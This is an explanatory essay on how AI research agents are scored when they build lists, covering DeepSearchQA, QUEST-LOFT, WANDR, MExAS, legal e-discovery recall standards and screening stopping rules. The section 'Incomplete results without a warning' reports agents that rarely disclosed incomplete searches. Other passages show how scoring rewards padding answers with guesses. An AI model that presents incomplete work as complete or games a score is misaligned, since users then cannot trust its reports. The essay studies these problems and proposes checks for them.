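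$$\text{mean } F_1 - \text{success rate} = (\text{share of answers in between}) \times (\text{their average } F_1)$$

For the Gemini agent, 24% of answers were partly correct, with an average F1 of 66%. Multiplying these two figures gives the 16-point gap. On WideSearch, most tables are partly correct.

Single-answer questions help keep that share down because both scores on them are either 0 or 1. Gupta and colleagues don't report how many there are, but of 67 questions counted from the public dataset, 22 have single answers and 45 have lists. If a third of all 900 questions have single answers, the Gemini agent's gap on the list questions alone is about 24 points. That is still much smaller than its gap on WideSearch, so single answers are only part of the explanation.

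The lists are also very short. The 45 in the count have a median length of three items, and most have between two and five. One of the longest has 11 restaurants. A few lists elsewhere in the dataset must be much longer, since at least one answer key is more than 3,000 characters long.

The two scores are closer on short lists for two reasons. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each item right would complete a three-item list 86% of the time, but would almost never complete an average English WideSearch table. Each miss also lowers partial credit more on a short list. Leaving out one of three items lowers F1 to 80%, whereas leaving out one of 939 cells lowers it to 99.9%.

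### Stopping too early and adding doubtful answers

An agent that has found three items often can't tell whether there is a fourth. Gupta and colleagues describe this as the difference between not having found something and knowing that it doesn't exist. In one question, the agent must find the school districts in Maricopa County, Arizona, that meet several conditions. The answer key has just one district, so an agent that found it could reasonably suspect that it had missed others.

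If the agent stops too early, its list is incomplete. If it keeps going and accepts weaker candidates, it may find everything but add wrong items. Gupta and colleagues give the example of an agent that lists the planets and includes Pluto. The two errors were about equally common for the Gemini agent: 13.7% of its answers missed something, and 10.3% were complete but included wrong items. Some of the incomplete answers may also have included wrong items, so the total share with wrong items was probably higher than 10.3%.

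On a question about the punctuality of US airports, GPT-5 Pro found a spreadsheet that apparently had all the data, but stopped after reporting that it couldn't open Excel files. The Gemini agent found the same data, kept searching other sources, and got part of the answer. GPT-5 Pro did at least report that its work was unfinished, which agents don't always do on larger collections.

Another question asks which botanists with papers in an Oxford collection never held the post of Sherardian Professor. GPT-5 Pro found the list of botanists but failed to remove those who had held the post. Gupta and colleagues classify this as a failure to know when to stop. It looks more like a failure to filter, because the agent already had the names and needed to check each one against the condition.

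Many DeepSearchQA questions name a source with complete data, such as the World Bank or a US government agency. The agent can stop once it has checked every country or state in that source. A job seeker who wants to find every vacancy has no such list to check. DeepSearchQA scores are therefore weaker evidence about open-ended searches than the benchmark's emphasis on stopping might suggest.

We can partly separate the two errors by comparing the Gemini agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview. The agent uses Gemini 3 Pro for its reasoning and has extra training in search (Haas and Basu Mallick, 2025, *Build with Gemini Deep Research*). It gave fewer partly correct answers than the model alone (13.7% against 20.8%) but about the same share of answers with extras (10.3% against 9.9%). Most of its advantage came from completing more lists, and it was no better at keeping wrong answers out of them.

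### Three ways to score a ten-item list

Suppose the answer key has ten items. One agent finds nine and adds nothing wrong, while another finds all ten but adds two wrong ones. The table compares F1, exact match and full recall, which gives credit whenever an answer includes every item in the key, even if it also includes wrong ones.

| Answer | F1 | Exact match | Full recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 right, 0 wrong | 18/19 = 94.7% | 0 | 0 |
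| 10 right, 2 wrong | 20/22 = 90.9% | 0 | 1 |
| 10 right, 90 wrong | 20/110 = 18.2% | 0 | 1 |
| 10 right, 0 wrong | 100% | 1 | 1 |

F1 favours the agent that missed one item, full recall favours the one that added two, and exact match fails both.

The rules also give agents different reasons to guess. Suppose an agent is certain of nine items and thinks a tenth candidate has a probability *q* of belonging on the list. If it doesn't belong, the key has only nine items. The expected F1 is

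$$\text{with the candidate: } q + (1-q)\tfrac{18}{19}, \qquad \text{without it: } (1-q) + q\,\tfrac{18}{19}$$

so the agent should include the candidate if *q* is above one half. Exact match has the same threshold, because the agent succeeds with probability *q* if it includes the candidate and 1 − *q* if it doesn't. The difference is in the cost of being wrong, which is about 5 points of F1 but the whole score under exact match. Under full recall, the agent should include the candidate however unlikely it is, and then every other candidate it can think of.

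The rules differ more when the agent knows its list is incomplete. Under F1, a guess is still worth adding if its chance of being right is more than half the current score. For an agent that has found five of ten items and listed nothing wrong, that threshold is one in three. Exact match discourages padding only while a perfect answer is still possible, and this agent has already failed, so the guess makes no difference to its score.

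Gupta and colleagues write that F1 strictly penalizes agents that output many guesses. That is true of the answer with 90 wrong items, but the penalty can be mild when there are few candidates. One of their questions asks in which of the years 2020 to 2023 Nvidia's share price grew by more than 125% and the US economy by more than 2.5%. The answer key lists 2021 and 2023. An agent that returned all four years without looking anything up would get an F1 of 67% and pass under full recall.

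None of the three rules gives an agent a reason to admit it found nothing. In DeepSearchQA, a wrong answer and a claim that no answer exists both count as fully incorrect, so an agent maximizing its score should always guess.

### QUEST-LOFT's full-recall rule

QUEST-LOFT, the benchmark of questions with sets of answers from Wikipedia, originally used full recall as its scoring rule. Its measure, "subspan exact match", gives credit for a list only if the answer includes every item in the key, and it does not penalize extra items.

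*Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* reports this measure alongside F1 and exact match for 18 methods, using 100 questions about 328 Wikipedia subjects. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, a different method scored highest on each measure. The table shows those three methods, then the third again with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash. In all four rows, the method first retrieves the 40 most relevant documents.

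| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Exact match | Full recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro: list answers with evidence, then check each | 93% | 82% | 83% | 57% | 67% |
| Pro: the same, with written reasoning and instructions specific to the benchmark | 94% | 77% | 80% | 62% | 65% |
| Pro: judge all 40 documents one by one | 76% | 90% | 78% | 47% | 80% |
| Flash: judge all 40 documents one by one | 55% | 98% | 64% | 29% | 94% |

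Gemini 1.5 Flash, the weaker model, got the highest full-recall score in the table (94%) and the lowest exact-match score (29%), so 65% of its answers were complete but included extra items. Anyone who saw only its full-recall score would think it had nearly solved the benchmark. With 100 questions, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance, though the difference between exact-match scores of 57% and 62% could easily be.

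Judging documents one by one leads to padding because the agent has to reject every wrong candidate as well as accept every right one. If three of the 40 documents are correct and the agent has an independent 2% chance of wrongly accepting each of the other 37, it will avoid extras only 47% of the time. So a short answer list can still require many correct decisions.

Some apparent extras may be correct answers missing from the key. After researchers revised QUEST-LOFT's answer keys, scores rose enough for them to conclude that a third or more of the "errors" in earlier experiments came from wrong or debatable keys. Full recall doesn't penalize an agent for finding an answer the question's author missed, so it can be a useful second score, but only alongside one that counts extras.

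### What eight attempts achieved

Gupta and colleagues also report that the Gemini agent's success rate rose from 67.2% with one attempt to 74.5% with two, 81.7% with four and 85.7% with eight. Haas and Basu Mallick add that these figures come from a subset of 200 questions, which is why the one-attempt rate differs from the 66.1% in the main results.

They label the comparison "pass@1" and "pass@8", where "pass" normally has the same meaning as in WideSearch's "Pass@4". Neither source describes a way to choose among the eight answers without the answer key, so 85.7% is almost certainly a best-of-eight score.

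As with Kimi K2 on WideSearch, the attempts tended to fail on the same questions. If attempts had been independent, at least one of two would have solved 89% of the questions, and at least one of eight would have solved nearly all. The reported rates imply that when one attempt failed, a second attempt at the same question also failed 78% of the time. All eight attempts failed on about one question in seven.

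### Scores in 2026

The first results were soon out of date. LatestLY's *Perplexity Deep Research Advanced Version Launched, Offers Accuracy and Higher Usage Limits* (2026) reported that in February the chief executive of Perplexity, a search company, announced 79.5% accuracy for its new research agent. In the same comparison, Kimi K2.5 scored 77.1%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.1% and GPT-5.2 scored 71.3%. In April, Haas and Tadepalli's *Deep Research Max* (2026) announced two new agents, one of which replaced the December agent.

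Scores from different test setups are hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.1% in Perplexity's list but only 24.0% in Gupta and colleagues' results, where half of its answers were fully incorrect. The model presumably had much better search tools in the later test, or was allowed to use them more.

The latest published results on both measures appear to be from June 2026, when Anthropic tested three of its own models at maximum reasoning effort. The models could search the web, read pages and run code. The last column shows the full-recall score, which is the sum of fully correct answers and those with extras.

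| System | F1 | Fully correct | Full recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent (first results) | 81.9% | 66.1% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.1% | 84.8% | 89.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 94.4% | 86.9% | 91.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 94.2% | 87.0% | 90.8% |

Claude Mythos 5's single-attempt success rate is slightly higher than the Gemini agent's best of eight, although the questions and tools differed. Both kinds of error also became rarer, with 6.0% of Mythos 5's answers partly correct and 3.8% containing extra items. The gap between F1 and the success rate fell to about 7 points. Mistakes in the answer keys could now account for a good part of the 13% of answers that still fail, since even a few wrong keys in a hundred would be a large share of that.

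The two measures are easy to confuse. Gupta and colleagues rank systems mainly by F1, but Google's launch post gives the success rate, 66.1%. Comparing that figure with Mythos 5's F1 of 94.2% would suggest a 28-point improvement, when the success rate rose by 21 points and F1 by 12.

More recent publications tend to give one DeepSearchQA score or none. In July, Anthropic reported only mean F1 for Claude Opus 5. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 covers two other search benchmarks instead of DeepSearchQA. OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* page, which covers tests from August, uses the strict rule, under which an answer counts only if it is complete and has no extra items. In October, *FALCA* reported only F1.

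## WANDR and MExAS: large collections and the limits of partial credit

The best agents now have F1 scores above 80% on WideSearch and DeepSearchQA, but scores are much lower on two other benchmarks from 2026. Perplexity's *WANDR*, released in July, requires agents to collect large sets of facts with a web page as evidence for each. In November, *MExAS* (Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents can find every relevant document in a large but fixed collection.

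WANDR stands for "Wide ANd Deep Research". Its 500 tasks require 170,495 records, according to a MarkTechPost article reposted by gmagazine. The median task requires 50 members and 245 records, but the mean is 341 records, so some tasks must be far larger than the median. Perplexity used a partly automated process to create the tasks from patterns in real usage, with identifying details removed.

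One task requires the agent to find at least 70 US-based companies that first announced a new chief executive or chief financial officer in March or April 2026. Each company needs an authoritative page about the appointment and one about the company's listing, which makes 140 records. Other tasks have more levels. An agent might have to find 20 companies, three employees at each and two supporting pages for each employee, or 120 records.

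### How WANDR turns cited pages into a score

A record consists of an item, a web address, excerpts from the page and an answer. Grading takes four steps:

1. The program opens each submitted page again.
2. It standardizes the names of companies, people and so on, and merges duplicates, so an agent can't reach its target by listing the same company under two names.
3. A language model checks that the page is usable and within the task's scope, that the excerpts really appear on it, and that they support every requirement. The record passes only if all of this is true.
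4. The program combines these verdicts, first for each member and then for the whole task.

Precision measures the quality of what the agent submitted, and recall measures how much of the request it fulfilled. Recall counts each missing item as zero, so an agent that delivers 50 of 70 requested companies scores zero on each of the other 20.

Perplexity reports both measures in a soft and a hard version. The soft score gives partial credit to a member with only some of its records right. The hard score counts a member only if everything required for it is right. gmagazine describes these rules in words, but for a simple task we can write them as formulas. Suppose a task requests *N* members with the same number of records each, and the agent submits *S* members, no more than *N*. If *q<sub>i</sub>* is the share of member *i*'s required records that pass, then

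$$\text{soft precision} = \frac{\sum q_i}{S}, \qquad \text{soft recall} = \frac{\sum q_i}{N}, \qquad \text{soft } F_1 = \frac{2\sum q_i}{S+N}$$

The hard scores count any *q<sub>i</sub>* other than 1 as 0. These formulas leave out the extra rules that tasks with several levels need for combining the verdicts.

For example, a task about the size of the median one might have 50 members with five records each. An agent might submit 40 members, of which six have all five records right, 17 have three right, and 17 have none right.

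| Score | Credit earned | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 6 + 17 × 3/5 = 16.2 | 16.2/40 = 40.5% | 16.2/50 = 32.4% | 36.0% |
| Hard | 6 | 6/40 = 15.0% | 6/50 = 12.0% | 13.3% |

The soft score is similar to item-level F1 and the hard score to row-level F1, so even the hard score gives partial credit for an incomplete task. The agent in this example completes only six of the 50 members and gets a hard F1 of 13.3%, but its whole-task success is zero.

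### Low scores even with partial credit

Those invented numbers give almost the same scores as the best system in Perplexity's tests. Perplexity ran six commercial research systems on all 500 tasks, and its own came first:

| System | Soft F1 | Hard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Search as Code | 36.3% | 13.3% |
| Anthropic | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Best of the other four | 12.1% | 3.5% |

By the formulas above, about 37% of the Perplexity system's soft credit and about 29% of the Anthropic system's came from members they completed. The rest came from partly correct members.

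The results don't include a whole-task success rate, but the hard F1 sets an upper limit on it. A perfect answer has a hard F1 of 100%, so Perplexity's average of 13.3% means that at most 13.3% of its answers were perfect. The true rate is probably far lower, because it could reach 13.3% only if every other answer contained no complete members.

Size alone doesn't explain why these scores are so much lower than on WideSearch. The average WANDR task has 341 records, while the average English WideSearch table has 939 cells. But one good page can fill hundreds of WideSearch cells, and the WideSearch scoring program doesn't check where a value came from. On WANDR, the agent has to find a page for each record and show that the page supports the answer.

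This requirement would catch some of the mistakes that Gemini 2.5 Pro made on WideSearch. An excerpt from a University of Houston page can't support a claim about Harvard's minimum grade average, and no page would support an invented entrance fee. The requirement wouldn't catch every false answer, since a page can be wrong or out of date.

It also means that a record can fail even when its answer is true. For Perplexity's system, 41.4% of pages missed a substantive requirement, and 57.5% of excerpts failed to support the full claim. If both percentages cover the same records, at least 16% of those records had an adequate page but an inadequate excerpt. A user who opened the page could still confirm some of those answers.

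The same system's soft F1 was 53.1% under a check that gmagazine calls "retrieval-only" and 36.3% under the full rules. The first figure is probably closer to what a user would get by clicking through to each source. It is still low, so strict rules about excerpts explain only part of the difficulty.

All six systems must have lost more credit on the records under each member than by delivering too few members. They delivered between 61.1% and 95.1% of the top-level members requested. If the system with the lowest figure had done everything else perfectly, its soft F1 would have been between 61% and 76%, depending on how its omissions were spread over tasks, but no system scored above 36.3%.

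Every system had lower soft recall than soft precision, as on WideSearch. Scores also fell sharply on tasks with more levels, where each member needs more correct records to be complete.

### Perplexity's own system in first place

Perplexity made the benchmark, ran the tests and sells the winning system, so the ranking needs an independent check. Its system may have had two advantages. The tasks came from real usage patterns, presumably those of Perplexity's own customers, so they may resemble the work that the company designed its system to do. The grading program also opens pages through a Perplexity service, which might work better on pages that Perplexity's search engine found than on others. The judge model, however, comes from OpenAI, which removes one possible source of bias.

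Search as Code is also a good technical reason why the system might do well. The agent writes a program that runs searches, filters the results, removes duplicates and determines when to stop, so ordinary software does the repetitive work. Hoang found a similar advantage on a smaller flight-filtering task. Because the comparison is between six complete systems, we can't tell from it how much of Perplexity's lead came from this method.

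The tasks and code are public, so others can rerun the tests, but doing so would be expensive. Perplexity's system cost $5.20 per task, or about 1.5 cents per requested record, and took a median of 14.9 minutes. A full run of 500 tasks would therefore cost $2,600 before grading. Across all the settings tested, the cost ranged from $0.03 to $324.83 per task, and a full run at the top price would cost about $162,000. A more expensive, higher-effort setting raised the Perplexity system's soft F1 to 44.7%.

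A useful and much cheaper first check would be to take the answers the six systems have already produced, open the cited pages through a different service, and have people judge a sample of the records.

### Seventy companies or all of them

WANDR has no list of correct answers, which avoids several problems that other benchmarks had with their answer keys. An agent gets credit for a valid company that the test's creators had never heard of, and Perplexity can include open-ended sets for which nobody could compile a complete key.

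The disadvantage is that recall means something different on WANDR. Suppose 200 US companies announced a qualifying appointment in March or April. An agent that found 70 of them, with good evidence for each, would get a recall of 100% on WANDR, but only 35% against a complete answer key.

The agent can also choose which 70 to submit. It will probably find the large companies first, because their appointments get more press coverage and clearer documentation. These might satisfy a user who wanted a sample of recent appointments, but a recruiter who wanted to contact every new finance chief would miss most of them, and those missing would tend to be the hardest to find by other means.

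On WANDR, the agent also knows when to stop because the task specifies how many items to find, whereas on DeepSearchQA it often has to decide for itself. If a task requests 70 companies, the agent can stop once it has 70 valid ones, without considering whether there are more. Doing well on WANDR therefore shows that an agent can collect many documented facts, but not that it can tell when it has found everything.

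A task could also request more members than exist. If only 60 companies qualified, no honest agent could get a recall above 86% on a request for 70, and without a complete key it would be hard to know that the task was the cause. An agent that is short of the target also has a reason to add doubtful members, as it would under ordinary F1. At a soft F1 of 36.3%, adding one more member should raise the score if the agent expects more than about 18% of that member's records to pass.

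*Breaking the Evaluation Paradox* describes a way to get a complete answer key without asking people to search for everything. Its test generator, VERITAS, uses conditions that are easy to check for any one item but don't help a search engine find the items that meet them. Making another task mostly requires computing hashes, which are random-looking numbers calculated from text. For example, a task might be to list every company in a register whose name has a hash ending in three zeros. The agent would have to go through the whole register, while the test's creators could compute the exact answer in seconds.

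Such a task measures whether an agent keeps going to the end of a list, but not whether it can recognize a relevant court case or find vacancies that nobody has listed in one place. The answer key is also complete only for a known set of candidates, so the method works for a company register but not for the open web.

### Every relevant document in a fixed collection

MExAS also starts from known sets of candidates, but the agent has to judge what each document means. It has ten collections of text from law, medicine, programming and fact-checking. The agent must find every relevant answer in a collection. Wolfson points out that missing a single legal case or treatment option can have serious consequences.

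The public copy of *MExAS* from the Cognitive Computation Group (CogComp) has about 494,000 rows, each apparently containing one document. Its ten collections vary greatly in size. The largest has 291,000 rows, three have between 50,000 and 61,000, and the other six have between 4,680 and 8,310.

Even the small collections contain a lot of text. One medical collection has 7,110 rows, with texts between 631 and 93,600 characters long. If every text were as short as the shortest, the collection would contain about 4.5 million characters, or roughly 750,000 English words, so the real total must be larger, probably many times larger. An agent could read it all in batches, but this would be slow and expensive, which creates a strong incentive to run some searches and read only the most promising results.

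Wolfson tested agents in two harnesses, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. A harness is the software that runs a language model as an agent and gives it tools for tasks such as searching and opening files. The best agent used Claude Opus 5.5 and had an F1 of 64.4%.

That score is low for a task that consists mainly of finding members. On Ko-WideSearch, the strongest agents had a membership F1 of 93% to 95%, but every set had an official, complete list that they could look up. In MExAS, the documents are all available, but nobody has marked which ones belong in the answer. The lower score is consistent with the idea that agents find a set's members well mainly when someone has already listed them. The comparison can't prove this, because the two benchmarks also differ in language, subject and models.

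As in the Fresno example, F1 alone doesn't show whether an agent mostly missed relevant cases or included irrelevant ones. An F1 of 64.4% could come from an agent that found about 47% of the relevant cases and returned nothing else, or from one that found all of them in a list that was more than half irrelevant.

### Incomplete results without a warning

The agents that Wolfson ran in Codex rarely acknowledged that their results might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of the collection. Wolfson calls this behaviour misleading but makes no corresponding claim about Claude Code, so the finding doesn't show that agents in one harness are more honest about their limits than agents in the other.

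An agent can read less than half of a collection and still return complete results. If a lawyer wants every contract that names a certain company, an ordinary text search can check all the documents without the agent opening most of them. Text search works less well for finding cases that support an argument, because judges can express the same idea in many different words. The best F1 was 64.4%, so the agents' lists must often have left out relevant documents or included irrelevant ones, and users of many of those lists would have needed a warning.

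The omission matters more here than it would on WANDR. Someone who asks for every relevant case and gets 50 can't tell from the list whether there are 50 in total or 150, whereas someone who asks for 70 companies and gets 50 can see that 20 are missing. The agent has information that would help, namely which searches it ran and which documents it opened.

At a minimum, the agent could report how many documents it reviewed and how it chose them. A user who read "Reviewed 3,000 of 7,110 documents, selected by keyword search" would know that the work wasn't exhaustive, though not how many relevant documents were missing. The harness could add this count automatically from its record of opened files, so the user wouldn't have to rely on the model to mention it.

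The agents may give no warning because they lose track of how much they have read, or because they keep track but don't report it. Researchers could test this by asking each agent how much of the collection it had reviewed and comparing the answer with the log. If the answers were accurate, a simple instruction to report this amount might solve much of the problem. Otherwise, the harness would have to supply the count.

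F1 can't capture any of this, because a list gets the same score with or without a warning. A separate score for disclosure would need to measure both how often the agent gives a warning when its list is incomplete and how often it gives one when the list is complete. An agent that attached the same warning to every answer would score perfectly on the first measure, but users couldn't tell from the warnings which lists needed more work.

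## What each score means for handing over bulk work

The value of an incomplete list depends on what the user plans to do with it. A sales team that asks for 500 dental practices and gets 400 can start calling them straight away. Each practice is a possible customer whatever else is on the list, so the team has about 80% of what it wanted.

Partial credit tracks value in a case like this, but F1 can still score the less valuable of two lists higher. Suppose a correct lead is worth $20 on average and a wrong one wastes $2 of someone's time. An agent that finds 400 of the 500 practices and adds nothing wrong has an F1 of 88.9%, and its list is worth $8,000. An agent that finds 475 but adds 200 wrong entries has an F1 of only 80.9%, but its list is worth $9,100. The team should look at recall first and use precision to estimate how much time it will waste. If a lead is useless without a working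 phone number, scores for whole rows are a better guide than scores for cells.

Full recall is the best score for a carmaker that has to warn every owner of a car with faulty brakes. Each owner it misses keeps driving a dangerous car, while a letter to someone who sold theirs last year costs almost nothing. Whole-task success is too strict, because one unnecessary letter would count as failure. But full recall doesn't penalize extras, so the carmaker still needs some limit on them. Even on DeepSearchQA, where the lists are short, the best agents tested in June 2026 left out at least one correct item in 8% to 9% of their answers.

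### When the list feeds a total or a decision

If someone wants a total, it matters which items are missing. Suppose an analyst is adding up the revenue of 100 companies, the largest of which earns 30% of it and the ten smallest 1% between them. Leaving out the ten smallest gives a recall of 90% and a total that is 1% too low, while leaving out only the largest gives a recall of 99% and a total that is 30% too low. In a ranking, one missing item can also put others in the wrong place. If an agent leaves out the third-largest of 50 companies, 47 of the remaining 49 are ranked one place too high.

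Some decisions need only a small part of the list. *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) studies medical reviews that collect all the research on a diagnostic test. A doctor may only want to know whether the test is accurate enough to use. The paper's better method updates its estimate of the test's accuracy after each relevant study and stops when the 95% confidence interval lies entirely above or below the doctor's threshold.

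They tried this on 135 questions from published reviews, measuring accuracy by the false positive rate (the share of healthy people whom the test wrongly flags) and sensitivity (the share of ill people whom it detects). For false positives, the method reached the same yes-or-no answer as the full evidence 97.0% of the time, although it had found only 31% of the relevant studies on average. For sensitivity, the figures were 92.6% and 42%. The averages of 31% and 42% include cases where the method never stopped early. When it did stop early, it had found only about a quarter of the studies.

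For comparison, Fletcher and Stevenson stopped each search once it had found 70% of the studies, which is only possible with the answer key. This gave the same answer as the full evidence 96.3% and 88.9% of the time, slightly less often than their own method did, even though their method found far fewer studies. This is probably because their method continues the search when the result is close to the threshold and stops early when it isn't. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) extends this idea by weighing the effort of more reading against the value of a better decision.

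This approach works only if the missing items resemble the ones found. An agent probably finds large, well-documented companies more easily than small ones, so an average based on its list could be badly wrong even with a narrow confidence interval.

### What a 90% complete list saves

An agent that returns 90% of a set can save its user much less than 90% of the work. The user can usually check a listed entry by opening one page, but to find missing entries they have to search again, without knowing whether there are any.

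In the timing study by Wong and colleagues, a person took an average of 2.33 hours (140 minutes) to complete a WideSearch table. The study doesn't divide this time between finding the members and filling in the facts, so suppose that finding takes 60 minutes and filling in takes 80. Suppose also that the agent fills in 90% of the rows without a mistake, and that checking a row takes a quarter as long as filling it in.

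A reader can see the gaps if the agent names every member and leaves a tenth of the rows otherwise blank, but not if it omits those members.

| Work left for the user | Gaps marked | Gaps unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| Searching again for members | 0 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Filling in the missing rows | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Checking the other rows | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total | 26 minutes | 86 minutes |
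| Share of the 140 minutes saved | 81% | 39% |

A better agent barely changes the second column. The user would still need 81 minutes with 99% of the rows and 80 minutes with all of them. If the user can't tell that a table is perfect, it saves only 43% of the work.

To save more, the user has to trust the agent enough to skip the second search. The whole-task success rate measures how often that trust would be justified. Web2BigTable's 38.5% is the highest rate reported above for WideSearch, and at that rate someone who accepted every table unchecked would get a flawed one about three times in five. The sales team might accept that failure rate, but the carmaker couldn't.

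The saving also depends on how hard the members are to find. Finding the sixteen universities in the civil engineering task might take 5 of the 140 minutes, and the saving would still be 65% if the agent left gaps unmarked. Finding a job seeker's vacancies might take 110 minutes, and the saving would fall to 14%. In both cases, an agent that reported where it had looked could shorten the second search, because the user could search only the places it had missed.

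A user who repeats the agent's search may miss some of the same items, since people working alone on WideSearch tasks produced a perfect table only 20% of the time.

### Lawyers who thought they had found three-quarters

People can also be confident in a list that is missing most of its items. *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System* (Blair and Maron, 1985) tested this with the two main defence lawyers in a large corporate lawsuit. Their IBM system held just under 40,000 documents, or about 350,000 pages, and could search for any word or combination of words.

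The lawyers said they needed at least 75% of the documents relevant to each request. They wrote 51 requests, and two paralegals who knew the case ran the searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for more searches until they stated in writing that they believed they had more than 75%.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents the searches had missed. They chose parts of the remaining collection that seemed likely to contain some, took random samples from them, and mixed the samples into the lawyers' ordinary reading so that the lawyers didn't know which documents were which. For the 40 requests they measured, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. At those rates, a lawyer who received 100 documents would have 79 relevant ones and be missing about 316 more. True recall was probably lower, because Blair and Maron didn't sample the whole collection.

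The searches failed mainly because people describe the same thing in different ways. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" along with relevant names, but some writers called it an "event", a "situation" or a "difficulty". According to Blair and Maron, critics of what had happened tended to say "accident", while people who might be to blame preferred euphemisms. The search was therefore likely to miss documents by the people whose words might matter most in court.

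Finding the missing documents took far more work than the original searches. For one request about "trap correction", Blair and Maron found that other documents called the same thing the "wire warp", the "shunt correction system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They spent more than 40 hours tracing these alternative names and stopped only because they ran out of time.

The lawyers judged documents carefully. When Blair and Maron gave them some of the same documents again, they made almost exactly the same judgments. They could recognize a relevant document, but they saw only what the search returned, and most of that was relevant. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, recall rose from 10.7% to 15.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

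A modern agent can try dozens of wordings and recognize a euphemism, so the 20% figure is a poor guide to how much an agent would find today. But a user could still overestimate how complete an agent's list is, as the lawyers did with their search, because the user sees only what the agent found.

### How courts decide when a search is complete enough

In US lawsuits, each side has to give the other the documents it asks for, and courts have had to decide how complete a search must be. In *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litig*, a case about chicken prices, federal magistrate judge Gilbert (2018) set out a detailed procedure and wrote that an estimated recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review. A review can still be adequate below that range or inadequate above it, because the number and nature of the missed documents also count. For example, missing one new and important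 letter matters more than missing twenty copies of a routine email.

To estimate recall, an expert on the case judges a random sample of 3,000 documents without knowing how anyone classified them before. When software has helped with the review, the sample comes from three groups. This example uses invented results:

| Group | Documents | Sampled | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
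| Marked as relevant | 100,000 | 500 | 450 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by a person | 200,000 | 500 | 10 | 4,000 |
| Excluded by software | 700,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 14,000 |

Estimated recall is 90,000 out of 108,000, or 83%. Only 2% of the documents in each of the last two groups are relevant, but those groups are so large that they contain a sixth of all the relevant documents.

Some agreements limit *elusion*, the fraction of documents identified as non-relevant that are in fact relevant, instead of setting a target for recall. A US court's 2018 opinion in *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al* uses this definition. In July 2026, a California judge approved an agreement on using AI to review documents in *James v. Cerebras*. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), the two sides must sample the documents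 that the AI rejects, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. By the usual formula, that takes up to 2,401 documents. Exterro's *E-discovery Case Law Alerts* quotes the order as requiring that elusion "shall not exceed 3%".

A low elusion rate can hide low recall. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million documents, of which 100,000 are relevant. The software marks 100,000 as relevant and gets 55% of them right, so recall is 55%. The 45,000 relevant documents it misses are only 5% of the other 900,000, so elusion is 5%.

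The problem gets worse when relevant items are rare. If 2% of a collection is relevant, software that rejects every document has an elusion rate of 2% and meets the 3% limit without finding anything. Someone who relies on a limit like this therefore also needs to know roughly how many relevant items the collection contains.

Ahmadia and colleagues argue against any fixed recall target, such as 75% or 80%, because the right level depends on what is at stake and what more searching would cost. Three of the five work for Relativity, which sells document review software and so has an interest in flexible standards. But their argument applies to the sales team and the carmaker, who would be unwise to use the same target.

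The side that receives the documents doesn't always see these estimates. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) describes a case in which the court refused to make LinkedIn disclose its elusion estimates. LinkedIn had already disclosed what the agreed procedure required, and the other side hadn't pointed to a specific failing in what it received. But the receiving side can't easily point to a document it has never seen, as Blair and Maron's lawyers discovered. Someone who hands a job to an agent can avoid this problem by asking for the estimate at the start.

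### Why medical reviewers need stricter rules

Medical reviewers usually aim for higher recall than lawyers. Scotti, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis*, examined 2,271 reviews of research published between 2017 and 2024. Only about 5% explicitly reported using machine learning, mostly to select studies, and some authors left out important details such as their rule for when to stop reading.

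Choosing a rule for when to stop screening is difficult, and *Evaluation of semi-automated record screening methods for systematic reviews of prognosis studies* reports no consensus on one. It describes proposals to stop after a fixed time, after a run of irrelevant records, or when a sample or statistical test suggests that few relevant records remain.

Repke, Tinsdeall and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Me Now, 'Cause I'm Having a Good Time Screening*, compared 15 such rules on 81 collections in which people had already judged every record. In each simulation, software repeatedly moved the most promising unread records to the top of the list, and the rule determined when to stop reading.

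The common rule of stopping after a set number of irrelevant records in a row did very badly, with an average recall of 34%. Repke and colleagues explain that readers often hit a stretch with nothing relevant before the software finds a new group of relevant records. An agent that gives up after a few fruitless searches could make the same mistake. It might exhaust one job board, find nothing new in three more searches, and never try the employers' own websites.

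Only one rule, a statistical test called CMH, always met its recall target. It stops the search only when the records read so far would be very unlikely if the target had been missed. With a target of 95%, average recall was close to 100%, but readers went through about a third of the records left after they reached the target. In a collection of average size, with 3,600 records, a reader who reached 95% after 1,500 would read about 700 more. One of the researchers helped invent CMH, though the team has published its code and the raw results of its simulations.

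Repke and colleagues warn against using legal stopping rules for medical reviews, because a recall target of about 70% would leave out too much evidence. The same warning applies to copying a stopping rule from any kind of bulk work to another.

### Sampling what the agent rejected

A user can borrow the lawyers' method to estimate how much an agent missed. Suppose the agent searches a fixed collection and rejects 7,000 documents. The user reads 300 of these at random and finds nothing relevant. If the true share of relevant documents among the rejects were *e*, the chance of this result would be about (1 − *e*)<sup>300</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives

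$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

so the user can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the rejects are relevant. A handy approximation is to divide three by the sample size.

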